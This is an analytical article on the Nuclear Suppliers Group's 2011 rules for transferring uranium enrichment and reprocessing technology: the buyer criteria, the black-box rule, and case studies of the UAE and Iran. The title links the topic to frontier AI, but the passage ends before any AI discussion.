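# The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 rules on enrichment and reprocessing transfers, and what they suggest for sharing frontier AI

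## What are enrichment and reprocessing, and what is the Nuclear Suppliers Group?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is an informal group of 48 governments that agree on common conditions for exporting nuclear material, equipment and technology. They publish those conditions as guidelines through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. In June 2011 the members, then 46, rewrote paragraphs 6 and 7 of the guidelines, which cover the sale of plants and know-how for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent reactor fuel. Both processes are used in nuclear power but can also yield material for a bomb. The 2011 rules set conditions that a country must meet before a member sells it either technology, and they favour supplying enrichment plants in a form that the buyer cannot copy.

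### The two processes

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that fissions readily in an ordinary reactor, and most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes are hard to separate chemically because they react in nearly the same way, so a centrifuge plant separates them by mass, even though the molecules containing them differ in mass by less than 1%.

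The operators first turn the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when gently heated. They feed the gas into a thin upright cylinder that spins at very high speed in a vacuum. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. A slow circulation up and down the cylinder strengthens the effect, and scoops draw off a richer stream at one end and a poorer stream at the other. Each machine raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly and handles only a trickle of gas, so operators connect machines in a cascade, a series of stages with many machines side by side in each. The richer gas moves forward to the next stage, and the poorer gas goes back to the one before.

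A plant that enriches uranium to 5% can also produce weapon material, which is typically around 90% uranium-235. The operator can feed the plant's product back in, or re-pipe the same machines so that the gas passes through more stages. Most of the work of reaching weapon grade is done by the time the uranium is fit for a reactor. Uranium at 20% or above counts as highly enriched. *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines* (Viski, 2012) mentions civilian uses for it in research reactors and the production of medical isotopes, so a stock of it is not proof of a weapons programme.

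Reprocessing recovers uranium and plutonium from spent reactor fuel. While a reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 in its fuel turns into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel with intensely radioactive waste. Remotely operated machines chop up the fuel rods and drop the pieces into hot acid. A solvent then takes up the uranium and plutonium, leaving most of the waste behind, and further steps separate the two. The uranium can be reused in fuel. The plutonium can be too, if it is mixed with uranium, but it can also be used in a weapon, and a weapon needs little of it. The first NSG guidelines, published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978), set the threshold for the strictest level of guarding at 2 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form.

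Fred McGoldrick, who negotiated nuclear cooperation agreements for the US government, described several concerns besides ease of conversion in *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology* (2011). Inspectors have trouble detecting promptly that material is missing from a reprocessing plant, and secret centrifuge plants are hard to find. If a country owns an enrichment or reprocessing plant, its officials who want a bomb could also gain influence, and neighbours who fear it will build one may develop "standby" capabilities themselves. McGoldrick saw little evidence that power reactors have the same effect, which is why suppliers sell reactors fairly freely but treat enrichment and reprocessing plants differently.

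Countries have still had legitimate reasons for wanting enrichment and reprocessing. Some doubted that foreign suppliers would keep providing fuel, some wanted to get more energy from their uranium, and others hoped to sell these services abroad. Prestige also mattered. According to McGoldrick, the economic case is weak for a country with only a few reactors, and most countries with nuclear power have never pursued either technology.

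### The treaty and the inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, divides its parties into two classes. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 are nuclear-weapon states, and they promise not to help anyone else acquire such weapons. All other parties accept inspections and promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and Article IV protects the parties' right to civil nuclear energy.

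Buyers of nuclear technology cite Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than any other provision. Its first paragraph preserves an "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination" and in conformity with the treaty's ban on weapons. In the second paragraph, the parties undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The article does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and governments have long argued over what it entitles a country to receive.

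Article X of the treaty also allows a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party makes that judgement itself, but it must explain its reasons and give three months' notice to the other parties and the United Nations Security Council. McGoldrick pointed out that a country could therefore lawfully acquire enrichment or reprocessing plants, stockpile weapon-usable material under inspection, give notice, and then build weapons without strictly violating the NPT. Viski cites North Korea, which left in 2003, as the precedent for withdrawal. The precedent is imperfect because North Korea had started from a Soviet research reactor and had not openly bought an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

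Inspections are based on Article III of the treaty, under which every non-nuclear-weapon state that has joined must conclude an agreement with the IAEA covering all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Diplomats call this a comprehensive safeguards agreement, or "full-scope safeguards". The state declares its material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they measure on site, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

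After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, an NPT party, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. According to Viski's summary, Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, concluded that the safeguards system had been correct but not complete. Inspectors could measure what a state declared and still miss a plant it kept secret.

The remedy was the Additional Protocol, which a state may sign in addition to its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) widened what states report and where inspectors may go. A state that accepts it declares government-backed research on the fuel cycle, even if the research involves no nuclear material. The state also describes every building on a nuclear site, its uranium mines, its exports of listed equipment and its fuel-cycle plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can visit many of these places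 on 24 hours' notice, or on two hours' notice if they are already inspecting another part of the same site. They can also take environmental samples, in which tiny traces of enriched uranium or plutonium may reveal undeclared work.

These powers have limits. Inspectors may not check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and a state can arrange "managed access" to protect commercial secrets or sensitive designs, as long as the IAEA can still satisfy itself that there is no undeclared activity. The larger limit is that the NPT requires non-nuclear-weapon states to have comprehensive safeguards but does not require them to sign a protocol.

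### How the group began

India stayed outside the NPT. On 18 May 1974 it tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive, made with the help of imports from Canada and the United States. Canada had supplied a research reactor, CIRUS, without safeguards, partly because the deal predated the IAEA. McGoldrick writes in *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* that India also exploited ambiguous wording in its agreements with the two suppliers.

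Suppliers were planning larger sales. France was proposing reprocessing plants for Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and West Germany had contracted to supply sensitive technology to Brazil. France was also supplying a power reactor to Spain, then outside the NPT, without requiring IAEA safeguards. A supplier that insisted on strict terms could expect to lose business to less strict competitors.

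*Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history that draws on newly released British archives, traces the idea of a suppliers' meeting to a July 1974 discussion between the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, and his planning staff. The United States invited the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan, and the seven countries met in London in 1975. In its invitation, the United States had already proposed "special restraint" in supplying enrichment and reprocessing equipment to states without nuclear weapons.

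France limited what the seven governments could agree on. It was not then an NPT party, it refused to create any formal institution, and it objected to rules that would favour NPT members. Above all, it would not make full-scope safeguards a condition of sale, which Canada, Britain and the United States badly wanted. British officials devised a substitute in which safeguards would spread by "contamination", so that any facility through which safeguarded material passed would also come under inspection. In November 1975 the seven settled on a text without full-scope safeguards, and eight more governments joined over the next two years.

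In January 1978 the fifteen governments wrote to the IAEA, which circulated their guidelines the following month. Most of them gave the same partly commercial motive in their letters, which was to take safeguards "from the field of commercial competition". A buyer had to guard what it received, accept inspection of it and promise not to make explosives, but it could leave the rest of its nuclear programme uninspected.

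Under the suppliers' 1978 rules, a country that bought an enrichment or reprocessing plant also had to accept safeguards on any plant of the same type that it later built. For at least 20 years, a "conclusive presumption" held that such a plant used the transferred technology, so the buyer could not escape inspection by claiming to have developed the process itself. The rule aimed to bring copies under inspection, not to prevent copying, and was more modest than the aim the group adopted in 2011.

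France agreed to cancel the Pakistani reprocessing plant. The group held no full meeting between September 1977 and March 1991. Stewart attributes this to the deadlock with France and to a change of interest in Washington, where President Carter's officials cared most about reprocessing and took the subject to another forum. Meanwhile, Pakistan pursued enrichment through a programme under A.Q. Khan, who had brought centrifuge designs from Europe. It did so largely by buying ordinary industrial parts that the guidelines did not cover. British officials had spotted some of these purchases as early as 1976 and had to approach other governments one at a time.

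Concern about Iraq's nuclear program brought the suppliers back together. In Warsaw in 1992, they agreed to control exports of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and other industrial uses. By then France had dropped its objection to full-scope safeguards, and the group made them a condition of new nuclear supply to any state without nuclear weapons.

### How the group works

The NSG has no treaty, no formal secretariat and no general budget. Members meet in plenary once a year, and Japan's mission in Vienna keeps the records and circulates the papers. The group's account of itself, which the IAEA reissued as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), describes guidelines that are not legally binding and that each member applies through its own law. The group decides by consensus, so one government can block any change to the guidelines. It does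 not vote on individual sales.

A company that wants to make a sale first applies to its own government. Officials check whether the item is on the trigger list, a catalogue of material and equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. It is called the trigger list because exporting a listed item triggers a demand for safeguards. The list covers complete enrichment and reprocessing plants and their specialised equipment. Controls also apply to the associated technology, which by 2007 included blueprints, training and working knowledge, but not information already in the public domain.

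If the item is on the list, the exporting government must obtain formal assurances from the government of the buyer's country. These rule out use in explosives, restrict resale, and require the recipient to accept new safeguards on what it bought if its existing safeguards agreement ends. A country that left the NPT after importing a plant would therefore still be bound by its promises to the exporting government. Even with these assurances, the exporting government should refuse a sale unless it is satisfied that the sale will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

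When a member government refuses to export dual-use goods, it notifies the other members, who agree not to approve the same kind of transfer without consulting it first. This makes it harder for a buyer refused by one supplier to get the goods from another. Each government still makes the final decision on its own exports and may add conditions to the common rules, which are a minimum.

The group's weakness is enforcement. In 2001 Russia sent fuel to India's Tarapur reactors, although India had no full-scope safeguards. Russia cited an exception for the safe operation of existing plants, but the United States and others considered the shipment a breach of the guidelines. McGoldrick points out that the group has no procedure for settling such a dispute, or for punishing or expelling a member.

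### The wording before 2011

The text on enrichment and reprocessing barely changed for 33 years. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Brazil* (2007) contains the last version before the revision. Under paragraph 6, suppliers "should exercise restraint" when transferring sensitive plants, know-how or material usable in a nuclear explosive. If they did transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology, they were to "encourage recipients to accept, as an alternative to national plants", a plant in which the supplier or several countries took part. They were also to promote multinational regional fuel-cycle centres.

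Paragraph 7 applied only to enrichment. The recipient had to agree that neither the plant it bought, "nor any facility based on such technology", would be designed or operated to enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent, and the IAEA was to be told of any consent. The limit therefore also covered later plants that copied the technology. But the machines could still enrich uranium above 20%, so the limit depended on the recipient keeping its promise.

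Neither paragraph defined restraint or gave a test for which buyers were acceptable. The general conditions, including full-scope safeguards, still applied. But a member could meet those conditions, obtain the 20% promise, and urge its customer to take a foreign partner. If the customer declined, the member could still sell it a national enrichment plant and argue that it had kept to the text.

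## What must a country do to qualify for a transfer?

In 2011 the members retained their earlier promise of restraint and added conditions to it. The new paragraph 6, printed in full in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), has five subparagraphs. Subparagraph (a) lists six criteria for the buyer's country. The other four cover the supplier's own assessment, IAEA inspection, consultation among members, and foreign participation in the plant. The paragraph applies to both enrichment and reprocessing, and to equipment and know-how as well as whole plants. Under paragraph 1, all of the guidelines except the controls on resale apply only to exports to states without nuclear weapons.

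The wording has barely changed since 2011. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013) has two renumbered cross-references and "therefore" in place of the legal term "therefor". The error remained in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), and the members agreed to correct it in 2019. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) contain the same criteria and subparagraphs as the 2011 text. The latest IAEA edition, Revision 15, dates from 21 April 2026. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's (2026) slides for that year's NPT review conference describe it as the result of a three-year round of changes to the control lists and show paragraph 6 under its old heading. The slides give no sign that the conditions changed.

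### "Should" and "at least"

Under paragraph 6(a), suppliers "should not authorise" a transfer unless the recipient meets, at a minimum, all six criteria. Because the guidelines are not legally binding, a government that sold a plant to an unqualified buyer would break its commitment to the other members but would not necessarily be acting illegally.

The words "at least" make the list a minimum. Suppliers should refuse a country that fails any one of the six criteria. They may still refuse a country that meets all six, because the sentence describes only when not to sell.

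### Restraint and the denial test

The opening sentence is broader than the list because it also covers material usable in weapons. Suppliers should exercise restraint, "especially" when entities on a state's territory are named in active denial notifications (notices of refused dual-use exports) from more than one member. According to the Carnegie Endowment analyst Mark Hibbs (2011), in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*, a notice stays active for two years.

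A supplier therefore counts the governments that have live notifications against companies or institutes in the buyer's country. At least two governments must have them to trigger the test, however many exports a single government refuses. The notifications circulate among members, so a supplier can check them more easily than an applicant outside the group can.

It is less clear what should follow if a country fails this test, but failure does not seem to bar a transfer automatically. The sentence containing the test only strengthens a general duty of restraint, and the outright "should not authorise" comes afterwards, in 6(a). A supplier that found two active notices against a minor trading firm could decide that they had little to do with the plant it wanted to sell. Hibbs therefore seems to go too far in treating the test as one of several grounds that barred India from these technologies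 in 2011.

### The six criteria

**Treaty membership and compliance.** Anyone can check whether a country is a party to the NPT. "Full compliance" with the treaty is harder to establish because the treaty created no body to rule on it. The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can find that a country has broken its safeguards agreement. Since Article III requires that agreement, a supplier can reasonably treat the violation as a breach of the treaty too. But the treaty also forbids making nuclear weapons, and a country could do a good deal of design work without touching nuclear material. Each supplier would have to judge for itself whether such work broke the treaty.

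**The safeguards record.** A country can fail the second criterion in any of three ways:

- The IAEA's staff, known as the Secretariat, have identified it as being in breach of its safeguards agreement, in a report that the Board is considering.
- The Board's decisions still call on it to take further steps, either to comply or to build confidence that its programme is peaceful.
- The Secretariat has reported that the IAEA is currently unable to implement the safeguards agreement there.

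A country may lose access once the IAEA Secretariat reports it for a breach, even if the IAEA Board has not yet reached a verdict. This is stricter than the general rule for trigger-list goods in paragraph 17 of the current guidelines, which says suppliers should only "consider" suspending exports when the IAEA reports a breach. If the Board then finds non-compliance, the group's members hold an extraordinary plenary within a month to compare policies and decide on a response.

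Suppliers have to judge whether a country is in breach, because only "serious breaches of proliferation concern" count for this purpose and the members did not define "serious". A late form about a laboratory sample presumably would not count and a hidden enrichment plant would, but suppliers could disagree about many cases in between.

The bar ends if the IAEA Board or the Security Council "subsequently decides" that there are adequate assurances that the country's programme is peaceful and that it is complying with its safeguards obligations. A country might also argue that it no longer fails the criterion once the Board has stopped considering the report and dropped its demands, since most of the wording is in the present tense. Either way, good behaviour alone is not enough, because the country depends on other governments to act. The Board is probably the easier route because none of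 its members has a veto, while any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a decision in the country's favour.

**Export controls.** The country must adhere to the NSG guidelines, which it can do without joining the group. For example, the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* lists diplomatic notes dated May 2016 in which India and Pakistan each announced that they would act in accordance with the guidelines. India specified the June 2015 versions and Pakistan the latest version, so a supplier might want to ask whether a declaration like India's covers later revisions. According to the NSG's own account, which the IAEA circulated in 2026, neither the group nor its members play any active role in verifying these declarations.

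The country must also have reported to the Security Council that it is implementing effective export controls under Resolution 1540. That resolution, adopted in 2004, requires all states to set up domestic controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Because the criterion relies on the country's own report, a country with good laws but weak enforcement could satisfy it. A supplier concerned about enforcement would have to use its wider discretion to refuse the transfer.

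**An agreement with the supplier.** The buyer's government must have concluded an agreement with the supplier's government that rules out explosive use, provides for "effective safeguards in perpetuity", and restricts resale. The signed text shows whether those assurances exist, and other paragraphs of the guidelines indicate what they should contain. If the IAEA decides it can no longer apply safeguards, the two governments should work out other means of verification, and a buyer that refuses them should return the supplied items on request. The buyer also needs the supplier's consent before transferring a supplied enrichment or reprocessing plant, or another plant of the same type derived from it.

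The agreement has to be with the particular supplier. A country therefore qualifies separately with each supplier, such as France or Russia, and only after that government has chosen to sign.

**Physical protection.** The country must promise the supplier to apply "mutually agreed" security standards based on current international guidelines, usually the IAEA document INFCIRC/225. The fifth revision of that document came out in January 2011, and the United States added it to its export licensing rules three years later (Federal Register, 2014). Another revision is under way, according to WNTI, an industry body for nuclear transport. Because the standards must follow current guidelines, a promise made under one edition may need renewing under the next. The two governments also negotiate how much protection the plant needs. The criterion requires only the commitment, so a supplier that wants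 proof of guards and fences must seek it separately.

The country must have committed to IAEA safety standards and must adhere to "accepted international safety conventions". The text does not name the conventions, but the Convention on Nuclear Safety is an obvious candidate. It has 98 parties, according to the UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026). Membership is easy to verify, but "adheres" could also mean compliance in practice. In the same statement, the UK government complained that Russia's presence at the Zaporizhzhia plant was preventing Ukraine from fully meeting its responsibilities under the convention. The criterion gives suppliers no guidance on a country like Ukraine, which is a party in good faith but has lost control of a plant.

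### What the supplier still has to decide

Under subparagraph (b), suppliers should consult the potential recipient to make sure that the technology is for peaceful purposes only, and may take into account any relevant factors "at their national discretion". For example, a supplier could consider how many reactors the country has, its fuel contracts, its relations with its neighbours, and its leaders' statements. The text does not rank these factors or specify how many a supplier must examine.

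Subparagraph (b) also refers back to two older provisions, the right of each government to add its own conditions and the general duty to refuse exports that might help to spread nuclear weapons. The group calls this duty the Non-Proliferation Principle and adopted it in 1994, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a brief from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, describes it as a positive obligation to examine transfers thoroughly, because a country's membership of the NPT may not guarantee its commitment to the treaty's aims. A supplier that doubts a buyer should therefore refuse the sale, even if the buyer meets all six criteria. Hibbs thought this discretion wide enough to make up for the more specific subjective criteria that negotiators had deleted from an earlier draft.

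Subparagraph (c), on inspection, is almost a seventh criterion. Suppliers should authorise a transfer "only when" the recipient has brought into force both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. Both are matters of record, but the exception is harder to apply. "Pending this", a country may instead be implementing "appropriate" safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including a regional accounting and control arrangement. Negotiators chose that wording with Argentina and Brazil in mind, and suppliers have disputed how long "pending" can last.

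Under subparagraph (d), the supplier should consult the other members about the non-proliferation terms of a transfer before beginning it. The supplier does not need their approval, and it could already have signed the contract and issued the licence. The subparagraph sets no deadline for the consultation and does not require the result to be published. It refers to another provision, now paragraph 17(b), under which suppliers consult on sensitive cases so that a transfer does not add to "risks of conflict or instability". This reference gives other members a textual basis for raising regional stability, which is not among the six criteria.

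Subparagraph (e) keeps the old advice that suppliers encourage foreign participation in the plant. Records of the negotiations could show whether a supplier did so. A buyer's refusal still does not prevent the sale.

| Provision | Evidence that would settle it | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | Active denial notices from two or more members | How much extra restraint they justify |
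| NPT membership and compliance | Treaty records, IAEA findings | "Full compliance" outside safeguards |
| Safeguards record | Secretariat reports, Board decisions | Which breaches are "serious" |
| Export controls | Declaration of adherence, report under Resolution 1540 | Little, since both are the country's own statements |
| Agreement with the supplier | The signed text | Whether the supplier wants to sign |
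| Physical protection | The commitment to the supplier | The standard the two governments agree on |
| Safety | Commitments and treaty records | Which conventions count, and what "adheres" means |
| 6(b), peaceful purpose | Whatever the supplier considers relevant | Nearly everything |
| 6(c), inspection | Agreements in force with the IAEA | "Pending this" and "appropriate" |
| 6(d), consultation | A record that it took place | How far to heed objections |
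| 6(e), multinational plant | A record of the offer | How hard to press |

### Eligible or entitled?

Under paragraph 7, which covers only enrichment, all states that meet the paragraph 6 criteria "are eligible for transfers" of enrichment plants, equipment and technology. That wording fits awkwardly with reading paragraph 6 as setting only minimum conditions. The suppliers also accept that their special arrangements for enrichment must be consistent with Article IV of the NPT and may not "abrogate the rights" of states that meet the criteria.

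A buyer that has met every condition could argue that a supplier must at least give a good reason for refusing. It could point out that the suppliers themselves call it eligible and refer to its rights, and that Article IV contains a promise to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of nuclear technology.

A US official took the narrower view that meeting the criteria makes a country eligible for a transfer but does not oblige any supplier to make one. The text mostly supports the official. Paragraph 6 includes the words "at least" and preserves national discretion. The criterion on intergovernmental agreements also supports this view, because a country cannot become eligible until a supplier agrees to sign one, and no supplier has to. The sentence about rights limits only the special arrangements in paragraph 7, which concern the form in which a supplier provides a plant, and it does not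 mention refusal. The text has no statement of eligibility for reprocessing.

On the narrow view, "eligible" in the opening sentence of paragraph 7 means only that 6(a) does not exclude the country, so the sentence adds nothing to 6(a). It is also unclear whether "the criteria in paragraph 6" means only the six in 6(a) or also the inspection condition in 6(c). A country that met the six but had no Additional Protocol might be eligible under paragraph 7 even though suppliers were still supposed to turn it down.

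The Russian edition of Revision 14, the IAEA's *Сообщение, полученное от Постоянного представительства Казахстана* (2019), translates "are eligible for" as *имеют право на*, which ordinarily means "have the right to". English is the original language, so the Russian wording does not settle whether qualified states have a right to enrichment transfers. Still, a Russian-speaking buyer could cite this official IAEA document as evidence that they do.

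Developing states outside the group make a broader argument that does not depend on paragraph 7. They say supply controls infringe their right of access to peaceful technology and breach the NPT's obligation to facilitate exchanges. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2025) traces this criticism in United Nations General Assembly resolutions of 2021, 2022 and 2024, which China, itself an NSG member, submitted and which passed with growing support. The narrow reading seems to better describe what the suppliers agreed to in 2011, but the word they chose makes a refusal harder to defend in public.

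### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has four power reactors at Barakah, which a South Korean consortium built. The UAE joined the NPT in 1995. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement has been in force since 2003 and its Additional Protocol since 2010, so it meets the inspection condition without needing the exception. The IAEA Board has not found it in breach of its safeguards obligations, and it is a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

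The UAE is one of the NPT's more cooperative members, but it might need to do some work to meet the export-control criterion. It is not an NSG member, and the IAEA page that lists the declarations by India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, has none from the UAE. A government can make such a declaration in a separate IAEA circular, so the absence does not prove much, but a careful supplier would ask for the document.

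The opening call for restraint could also be a problem. A.Q. Khan's smuggling network ran part of its business through companies in Dubai, and a large trading port attracts firms that buy on behalf of others. Two active denial notices against such firms would be enough to trigger the call for restraint, even if the government had done nothing wrong.

The agreement criterion produces the strangest result, because the UAE comes close to meeting the whole list even though it has promised not to use the technology. In 2009 it signed a 123 agreement with the United States, the kind that US law requires before significant nuclear exports, and undertook not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. Its own nuclear law of the same year contains a similar ban. If the UAE changed its policy, it would have to revise or break the US agreement, and any other supplier would still need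 to sign its own agreement with the UAE. That supplier would also have to decide under 6(b) whether four reactors justified an enrichment plant. On McGoldrick's view of the economics, the commercial case would be weak.

### Iran

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 and has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974, so it has the basic legal commitments, but its record disqualifies it. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement in September 2005 and again on 12 June 2025. The second finding counts against it under both the compliance criterion and the safeguards criterion. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites later that month, and in July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. If the IAEA Secretariat reported that the agency could not implement the safeguards agreement, that would be a separate ground for refusal,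 whatever Iran's reasons for keeping inspectors out.

Iran does not meet the inspection condition either. It signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but did not ratify it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006 and again from 2016, under the 2015 nuclear deal, but stopped in February 2021. Iran also does not belong to a regional accounting arrangement of the kind mentioned in the exception.

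The 2015 Iran deal is a useful test of how a country might escape the safeguards criterion. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, and that December the Board closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons-related work. Iran could then have argued that its case was over. But the Council also required nuclear sales to Iran to go through a special approval channel, which is hard to reconcile with a decision that adequate assurances already existed. The stronger reading is that the two bodies settled a dispute and agreed on a period of supervision, without making the finding that 6(a) requires. After the events of 2025, Iran would need a much clearer decision from one of them, as well as a protocol in force and a supplier willing to sign an agreement.

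Refusing a sale to Iran would not remove what it already has. Khan's network supplied Iran with centrifuge technology outside the guidelines, and paragraph 6 applies only to exports by NSG members.

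## What does a black-box transfer give, and what does it withhold?

Paragraph 6 covers who may buy. Under paragraph 7, the buyer of an enrichment plant should get working machines and the means to run them, while the supplier keeps the knowledge needed to build more. Diplomats call this a black-box transfer, although the phrase does not appear in the text that the IAEA circulated in July 2011. The United States initially proposed a strict version, which Viski sums up as a transfer of capacity without technology.

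Running a centrifuge cascade takes trained operators, steady power and some understanding of what can go wrong. Building one takes much more, including rotors that last for years at very high speed and factory methods for making thousands of them alike. Paragraph 7 calls this design and manufacturing knowledge "enabling" technology. A country that has it can build another plant without inspectors knowing, rather than being limited to the plant it bought.

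### The 20% limit

Under 7(a), the supplier should seek a legally binding commitment from the buyer's government that nobody will modify or operate the plant to enrich uranium above 20%. The commitment also covers any other plant that contains the supplied equipment or is based on the technology. The members evidently thought a buyer might still manage to build a copy.

The 2011 text drops the supplier's power to consent to higher enrichment, which was still in the version the IAEA circulated in 2007. It also calls for a binding promise from the recipient, where the old text required only that the recipient "agree". The new wording is looser in one respect, because suppliers now only have to "seek" the promise. A supplier that sold the plant after the recipient refused would have departed from the old text, but under the new one it could argue that it had met 7(a) by asking. It would still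 need the assurances against explosive use in paragraph 6.

Under the second half of 7(a), which is new, suppliers should seek to design and build the plant to preclude enrichment above 20% "to the greatest extent practicable". The qualification matters because the same machines can enrich past 20%. But a designer can arrange the cascades and their pipework for reactor fuel, so that going higher would take time and alterations that inspectors would have a good chance of noticing.

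### Keeping back the design

The black-box rule in 7(b) applies to any enrichment technology demonstrated "on a significant scale" by 31 December 2008, which covers centrifuges and the older gaseous diffusion process. Suppliers should avoid, "as far as practicable", transferring enabling design and manufacturing technology. They should also seek the buyer's agreement to take the equipment, or a plant ready to operate, under conditions that "do not permit or enable replication".

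The condition sets separate tests for whether a transfer would "permit" or "enable" the buyer to replicate the plant. A contract that forbids copying meets only the first, because the buyer may still be able to copy the plant. To meet the second, the supplier has to withhold the drawings, deliver finished machines and have its own people do the work that would reveal how the machines are made.

The black-box rule lets suppliers share some enabling technology. Paragraph 7(b) lists "enabling technologies" among the things a buyer may accept under no-copying conditions, so a supplier that found it impracticable to withhold everything could hand some over in return for a promise not to copy it. The November 2008 draft, known as the "clean text", which McGoldrick quotes, was slightly firmer. Its no-replication conditions applied "at a minimum", and it referred to "an agreement", which became "an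 appropriate agreement" in the final text. Canada had resisted the black-box approach because it hoped to buy centrifuges and improve on them.

According to Viski, the strict American version would have required suppliers to sell only complete, turnkey systems and, with the buyer's consent, to take a direct part in operating them. Under the adopted text, a supplier may sell equipment as well as whole plants, and its continued involvement is to be encouraged under 6(e) but is not a condition of sale.

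The rules also make an exception for safety and regulation. A government that licenses an enrichment plant has to know what happens if a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride leaks or a rotor breaks apart, and the people installing the machines need instructions. Suppliers should therefore share what is needed for regulatory purposes and for safe installation and operation, "without divulging enabling technology". The supplier has to decide where safety information ends and design information begins, but the two overlap, because an engineer who knows enough about a rotor to predict how it will fail also knows something about how it is built.

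### Why reprocessing is left out

Paragraph 7 has no counterpart for reprocessing plants, although plutonium is as useful in a weapon as highly enriched uranium. This is probably because suppliers have little left to withhold. McGoldrick notes that centrifuge and gaseous diffusion technology remain classified, while reprocessing technology was declassified many years ago. The chemistry is in the open literature, and a competent chemical industry can make much of the equipment. Building a large plant that runs reliably behind heavy shielding is still difficult, but it requires engineering experience more than secret knowledge.

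The 1978 rule that put copied plants under inspection covered reprocessing. McGoldrick records that the members dropped the rule in 1992, when they made comprehensive safeguards a condition of supply, because a country with all its nuclear material under inspection must also declare any copied plants. When the group later exempted India from comprehensive safeguards, no remaining guideline required India to put a copied plant under inspection.

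### New technology and partnerships

A strict black-box rule would make joint research impossible, because partners who are inventing a process together cannot hide it from each other. Under 7(c), participants in a "cooperative enrichment enterprise" may therefore develop a technology, such as laser enrichment, that nobody had demonstrated on a significant scale by the end of 2008. Once the partners are about to deploy a prototype, any transfer of the resulting plants and equipment falls under 7(b). The members defined a prototype as a system operated to confirm that the process could work for large-scale separation, so the black-box rule should apply before the first serious trial and well before commercial production.

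By then a partner may have learned a great deal. Under 7(c), the rule applies to later transfers of "facilities and equipment", but engineers keep what they learned in the laboratory. A country that joined a project early could therefore gain more enabling knowledge than one that bought a finished plant. The cut-off also depends on undefined terms. A much-improved centrifuge designed in 2020 is presumably still the same "particular enrichment technology" as its predecessors, but a supplier that wanted to share it could argue otherwise.

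Suppliers may also propose different arrangements for new technologies, as long as they consult the group and the arrangements are equivalent to 7(b). Members agreed to review all enrichment arrangements every five years from 2013, to keep up with changes in technology and commercial practice. On that timetable, the next review is due in 2028.

The exemption in 7(d) is broader because it also covers existing technology. Partners in a cooperative enterprise may hold enabling technology and share it among themselves if they agree to do so through their usual decision-making. Two companies incorporated in different countries qualify as such an enterprise if they are jointly developing or producing something. A government that wanted centrifuge designs would therefore do better to become a partner than a customer, though the existing partners would have to admit it.

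The largest such partnership guards its technology more closely than 7(d) requires. Enrichment Technology Company (ETC) develops and makes centrifuges, which its two owners use to enrich uranium. The owners are Urenco, which Britain, Germany and the Netherlands set up under a 1970 treaty, and the French company Areva, whose fuel business is now called Orano. Although the French company owns half of ETC, the 2005 agreement behind the partnership lets it use the centrifuges but does not give it access to the classified design information, according to McGoldrick.

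### Inspectors and guards

Secrecy about centrifuges complicates inspection by the IAEA, whose inspectors need to confirm what a cascade is producing without learning how its machines work. Under 7(e), the supplier and the buyer's government should design the plant to make inspection easier. They should consult the agency as early as possible in the design phase, and in any event before construction starts, because it is much cheaper to plan measuring points and inspectors' routes before the plant is built.

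Under 7(f), suppliers should satisfy themselves that the buyer's security is "equivalent or superior to their own", but suppliers' own security is not always good. A.Q. Khan obtained centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch subcontractor in Urenco's programme, so the technology's most damaging leak came from the supplier's side, where no black-box rule applies.

The purpose stated in 7(f) is also narrow. The security arrangements should protect the plant and its technology from use or transfer "inconsistent with the national laws of the receiving State". This covers theft, smuggling and misuse by disloyal employees. A government that decided to misuse its own plant could change the law first, and guards who answer to that government would not stop it.

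### Urenco's plant in New Mexico

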